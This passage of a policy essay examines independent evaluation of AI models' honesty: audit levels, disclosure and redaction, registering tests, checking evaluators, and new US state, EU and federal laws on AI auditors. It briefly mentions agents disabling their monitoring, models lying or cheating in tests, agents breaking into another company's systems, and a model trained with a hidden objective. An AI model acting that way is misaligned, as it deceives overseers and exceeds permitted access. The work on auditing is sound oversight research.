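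| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

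Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately and that level 3 might be possible by early 2027. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. From level 3 upward, someone other than the developer would have to pay.

They also give sample conclusions. At level 1, an auditor might say that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, an auditor could say it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A level 1 auditor can't make the second claim because it has mostly taken the company's word for what happened internally.

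Larkfield's test would reach level 1 at best. A level 2 auditor could check whether Larkfield tested the same version of Osprey that customers use, and whether the developer had selected its most flattering results.

The levels are a useful warning against overconfidence, but they describe an evaluator's access better than its skill. Conclusions in the same report may also rest on very different evidence, so it would help to give a level for each conclusion as well as for the whole report.

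### Reasons for keeping things back

Evaluators often can't publish everything they know. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, and that some developers don't reveal who the evaluator was. Developers have good reason to protect an unreleased product, but a veto over findings would skew the public record, as the DeWitt clause did.

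A developer's terms of service can discourage testing even when the evaluator has signed no contract. Someone who repeatedly tempts a model to lie or break rules can look like an attacker, and may lose their account or face legal action. Developers do need to stop real attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor" that would protect testers who act in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this without waiting for a law. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that would benefit, but the proposal would protect only testers who meet its conditions.

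Security can also justify leaving things out. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous content, attack methods, and test items that developers could train on. It distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need the full details to fix a fault.

Evaluators can follow this advice and still publish most findings about honesty. Instructions for making an agent switch off its monitoring could help an attacker, but knowing that the agent did so in 12% of runs probably wouldn't. An evaluator can usually remove the method and keep the number. A developer that wants the number removed too should have to give a specific reason, and the evaluator should note in the report that a number is missing. METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions is a step toward this.

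When an evaluator has to leave out details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the report. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary if the auditor confirms that it is fair, and would send disputes over redactions to arbitration. The public would still have to trust someone, but not only the company that requested the cuts.

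### Registering tests and depositing scenarios

An evaluator can make selective publication easier to spot by registering each test before running it. The entry would name the model and the client, define what counts as a lie, and state the number of scenarios and the main measure. If Larkfield had registered three sets and published one, anyone could have asked about the other two. The entry has to stay public even if the evaluator abandons the test, unlike the test plans that AMTSO takes down. Reuel and colleagues have a field for a link to such a registration, but it was blank for all 635 of their benchmarks.

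An evaluator can register its scenarios without making them public. It can deposit a copy with a third party and publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The third party could later confirm that the evaluator used the registered scenarios, and could rerun some of them.

ISED thinks impartial bodies, including government institutes, are well suited to holding hidden test items. NIST has launched a program to evaluate models on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. How much to hide is still debated. ISED points out that developers can use published items to generate similar training material, so an evaluator may have to withhold a large share of its items. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing even one example would tell readers a lot and keep most of the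 benefit of secrecy.

A developer could still see the scenarios when they run on its servers, so Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on them without permission. Evaluators can also add distinctive text to the scenarios, which may later let them detect that a model has trained on them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

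### How developers may quote a result

Careful disclosure achieves little if the developer's advertisement says only "97 percent honest". AI evaluators could write rules like the TPC's Fair Use policy into their contracts. A developer that quotes a result would have to:

- name the exact model version and the test date, and link to the full report;
- say what the evaluator measured, such as lies in direct answers, and not just call the model honest;
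- include the margin of error, and not claim a lead over a rival if the difference could easily be luck;
- give the overall result as much prominence as any favorable part of it;
- say who paid, and not describe a test as third-party if the developer ran it;
- stop advertising the result when it expires or the model changes.

The evaluator would also need the right to publicly correct misleading quotations, although it might hesitate to embarrass a client. Some developers would find an accurate sentence about Osprey useless for marketing and look for an evaluator with looser rules, so the rules would work better if many evaluators adopted them together.

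### Does disclosing a conflict remove its effect?

Readers who know only about a conflict of interest can't work out how far to adjust a result. Larkfield's $1.2 million software contract is a good reason for suspicion, but it took the reread answers and the unpublished sets to calculate that the honesty figure should fall from 97% to 82%.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Unlike advisers in a coin-guessing experiment, AI evaluators have a professional reputation at stake, so the effect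 on them could well be smaller.

It was no secret who paid for S&P's bond ratings and Gujarat's pollution audits, but this openness did not prevent the problems with either. However, Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits may improve when auditors paid by their clients publicly disclose the terms.

Disclosures can also be false or incomplete, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures are hard to verify. If Larkfield had run a fourth set of scenarios and registered none of the tests in it, readers could not know.

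## Who should check the evaluators, and what does the law now require?

If Larkfield had hidden a fourth set of scenarios, an inspector with the right to search its records might find it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed, has that right over financial auditors. AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector. The TPC certified its own auditors, but they checked results against a detailed public specification, and no such specification exists for honesty tests.

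### Checking competence

In accreditation, an outside body checks that an organisation's staff and procedures meet a published standard. ISO/IEC 17025 is the main international standard for testing laboratories. The newer ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify companies' systems for managing AI. ISO/IEC 17025 fits behavioral evaluators better because they measure what a model does, while certifiers examine a company's procedures.

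An accreditor could check that Larkfield keeps a record of every run, trains its graders and has rules on conflicts of interest. It would probably notice if nobody had ever measured how often the automated grader was wrong. But it would be unlikely to notice that Larkfield had graded one client's doubtful answers leniently.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can follow its method perfectly and still make claims the method can't support. Their example of how to validate a method comes from nuclear safety, where the US regulator's guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactors with experimental data. To validate an honesty test similarly, researchers would have to show that AI models that lie more in the test also lie more in ordinary use. They would need records of ordinary use, which developers and customers hold, and a reliable way to find the lies in them.

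Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They suggest starting with what an accreditor can verify now, such as expertise and record-keeping, and adding requirements as researchers validate methods. Until then, evaluators should disclose when they have no validated method for a question.

Proficiency tests check an evaluator's work on cases with known answers. Forensic laboratories already use them, and the standard ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisations that run them. For AI, an examiner could train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether evaluators detect it. Anthropic researchers tried this in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its internal workings or training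 data, so it may have failed more because of limited access than lack of skill.

It is harder to test whether an evaluator can measure a rate. Suppose an examiner trains a model to lie in 10% of situations, and an evaluator reports 4%. The evaluator may have graded leniently, or it may have chosen situations where the training had less effect. To know the true rate, the examiner would need a trusted test of its own, and that test would also need to be validated. Grading alone is much easier to examine. The examiner could give the evaluator 500 records in which several people had already agreed which statements were lies, and count its mistakes.

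An evaluator that knows it is being tested will be careful, so an announced test can show competence but not honesty. Kalkar and colleagues propose hiding some test cases in evaluators' routine work where possible. A planted model that seemed to come from an important client could also reveal favoritism, but the client would have to cooperate.

### Checking particular reports

A checker could repeat a random sample of an AI evaluator's reports, much as in Gujarat. If the evaluator writes 50 reports a year, five of them lenient, and the checker repeats ten, there is a 69% chance that the ten include at least one lenient report. If only one of the 50 is lenient, the chance falls to 20%.

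That may not be enough to deter an evaluator from favoring its biggest client. In the earlier example of the leniency model, a 20% chance of detection would make leniency unprofitable with the smaller client but not with the bigger one, so the checker should repeat reports on big clients more often.

Back-checks, in which someone else reruns the evaluator's scenarios, are possible now if the evaluator shares those scenarios and the developer keeps the tested version of the model available. A back-check can't show that the scenarios were too easy, but a rival evaluator could show this by writing its own. But if the first evaluator reports a cheating rate of 3% and the rival reports 9%, readers won't know which to believe, and the rival may be hoping to win the client.

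Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disputes to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. The company under evaluation could challenge a finding, and unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. But the company has no reason to challenge an overly favorable finding. The TPC also let rivals object, and AI evaluators could do the same today by publishing each challenge with their answer. However, challengers can find errors only in what the evaluator has disclosed.

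Kalkar and colleagues, borrowing from the PCAOB, propose an oversight body that would inspect evaluators' files. It would select some evaluations at random and others because they were especially important or had drawn credible complaints. It would then accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose evidence did not support its conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from taking new work. An inspector could find Larkfield's unpublished scenarios by comparing its computing bills with the runs it had reported.

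Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Possible now for behavioral tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Poor records, untrained graders and missing conflict rules | Leniency in a particular report | Partly, because most methods still need validation |
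| Proficiency test | Grading mistakes and failure to find a planted behavior | Favoritism, if the evaluator knows it is a test | Yes for grading and hidden behaviors, but not yet for measured rates |
| Back-check | Lenient grading and missing runs | Scenarios that were too easy | Yes, if the tested version is still available |
| Replication by a rival | Easy or unusual scenarios | Mistakes that both evaluators make | Yes, at least for released models |
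| Challenge procedure | Errors in the published report | Anything the evaluator did not disclose | Yes |
| Inspection | Hidden results and unsupported conclusions | Methods that the whole field wrongly trusts | Yes, but no inspector has the legal power |

### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a voluntary designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria.

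Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but those that do can choose which one and pay it "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. The agency must consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses, whether it is free from their control, and whether it keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment.

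The agency will have to settle some difficult cases. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An evaluator that regularly needs that much help arguably depends on the developer operationally. The law also does not limit how much of an IVO's revenue may come from one client.

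Lawmakers weakened SB 813 considerably before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that in an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. This would have made a certificate extremely valuable and increased the reward for leniency. In the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but lawmakers removed the commission in August.

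The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the term covers audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A public ranking like Gray Swan's would probably not be covered.

Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent, because auditors mainly have to describe their services and methods. But the law's independence rules are more specific than SB 813's:

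- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a system it designed for the client.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the client while working on its audit.
- Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

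If METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit under these rules, the person who was discussing a job at Anthropic could not have worked on it. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them apply the day after they finish, so the hope of a job with the client could still influence them.

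The state may investigate complaints, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report violations. These powers are useful, but the law does not provide for routine inspections, so enforcement will depend largely on complaints. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

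### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, the law will require yearly audits of large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

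The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other and forbids payments that depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers an auditor that also sells the developer other services. Auditors must have relevant expertise, but no public body licenses them or checks their work.

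The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, not how often its models lie. The law mainly requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer writes this framework, including the thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous, so it could set undemanding thresholds and pass the audit by following them.

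The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as security allows. The report must list the auditor's methods and its staff's conflicts of interest, which is more than most AI evaluations now disclose. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bad publicity would probably matter more than these fines to the largest developers.

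### Connecticut and the European Union

Connecticut is trying a small pilot in which its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. A research institute must then evaluate the program and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Participation is voluntary for AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that the IVOs will assess systems against standards the state sets, and that a company can use a successful verification as supporting evidence in a civil case.

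The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside tests of models' behavior. Signing it is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Meta declined in 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks, which include loss of control. The developer appoints the evaluators. The code defines independence much as California does, but also rules out financial dependence on the developer.

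A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the developer's incentive to search hard.

| Law | Who must be evaluated | Who chooses and pays | Main test of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
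| California SB 813 | Nobody | A developer that wants an assessment | No operational or management dependence, and no payment for results |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | The company under audit, unless another law provides otherwise | No tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest in each other, and no payment for results |
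| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | The state approves up to five IVOs, and companies volunteer | Set through the state's approval process |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions | The developer appoints the evaluator | No financial, operational or management dependence |

None of these laws takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, though assigning auditors independently was an essential part of the Gujarat experiment. All of them allow some form of issuer-pays arrangement, and a ban on fees that depend on the results doesn't stop a developer from rehiring a lenient auditor.

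### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the federal proposals. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI-licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This could stop developers from suing evaluators over bad ratings, as CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs. But it would also protect careless evaluators from lawsuits by people who relied on their reports, and the fear of such lawsuits is one of the few things that discourage evaluators from being lenient.

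The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, originally required very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Two other proposals would create such a regulator. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators wouldn't rely on developers for their income, though they would be dependent on the government of the day.

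### Should governments license private evaluators?

The idea behind IVOs owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. To prevent a race to the bottom, the government would withdraw the licences of regulators that failed to achieve the outcomes.

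Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, was the source of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary laws. In Fathom's own survey, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, although few had probably thought about the idea before hearing it described.

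Hadfield and Clark's argument depends on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator has succeeded. When the goal is honesty, the government often can't tell, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for years while attracting clients from stricter ones.

Critics also worry that a licence would give the public false assurance. Keller Scholl points out that the credit rating agencies had official designation when they misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. The software industry's trade group, BSA (2026), similarly warned that designation under SB 813 would lend credibility to evaluators whose quality varied widely. The law doesn't require an IVO to have any minimum experience, outside accreditation or independently validated methods.

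BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, and it would prefer companies to assess their own high-risk AI, so it has a stake in the outcome. But it is right about what the law leaves out. Supporters can reply that the agency is free to add these requirements by 2028. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each designation to particular kinds of work, so an IVO approved to test AI classroom tutors would not automatically be allowed to test hacking skills. Without licences, buyers may rely on an evaluator's client list instead.

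The companies could also capture the licensing body. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers have knowledge the agency needs, but they also have an interest in easy criteria. Even the PCAOB has had trouble staying independent of the firms it inspects. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it revise the files before the inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

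The KPMG case is a good argument for strict rules on hiring inspectors, but not for abandoning inspection, since KPMG would probably not have wanted the lists if inspections had no consequences. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid the oversight body from conducting evaluations itself, so that it never judges its own work. They also suggest that a body outside the government might be better protected from political changes and could pay higher salaries.

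The shortage of qualified people is harder to answer. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Kalkar and colleagues add that today's evaluators are few and often belong to the same social circles as developers' staff. Evaluators and developers who share views about AI risk may also overlook the same problems.

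Illinois requires audits from only a few very large companies, so a few dozen experts could probably manage the first round. Defenders of the law can also fairly say that compulsory audits will create the demand a profession needs. But accreditors, back-checkers and inspectors need much the same skills as the evaluators they check. If they all come from one small group, many will be judging former colleagues or possible future employers. Government institutes and universities could supply some people from outside that group, and accountants or forensic scientists could check records and conflicts of interest without knowing much about AI.
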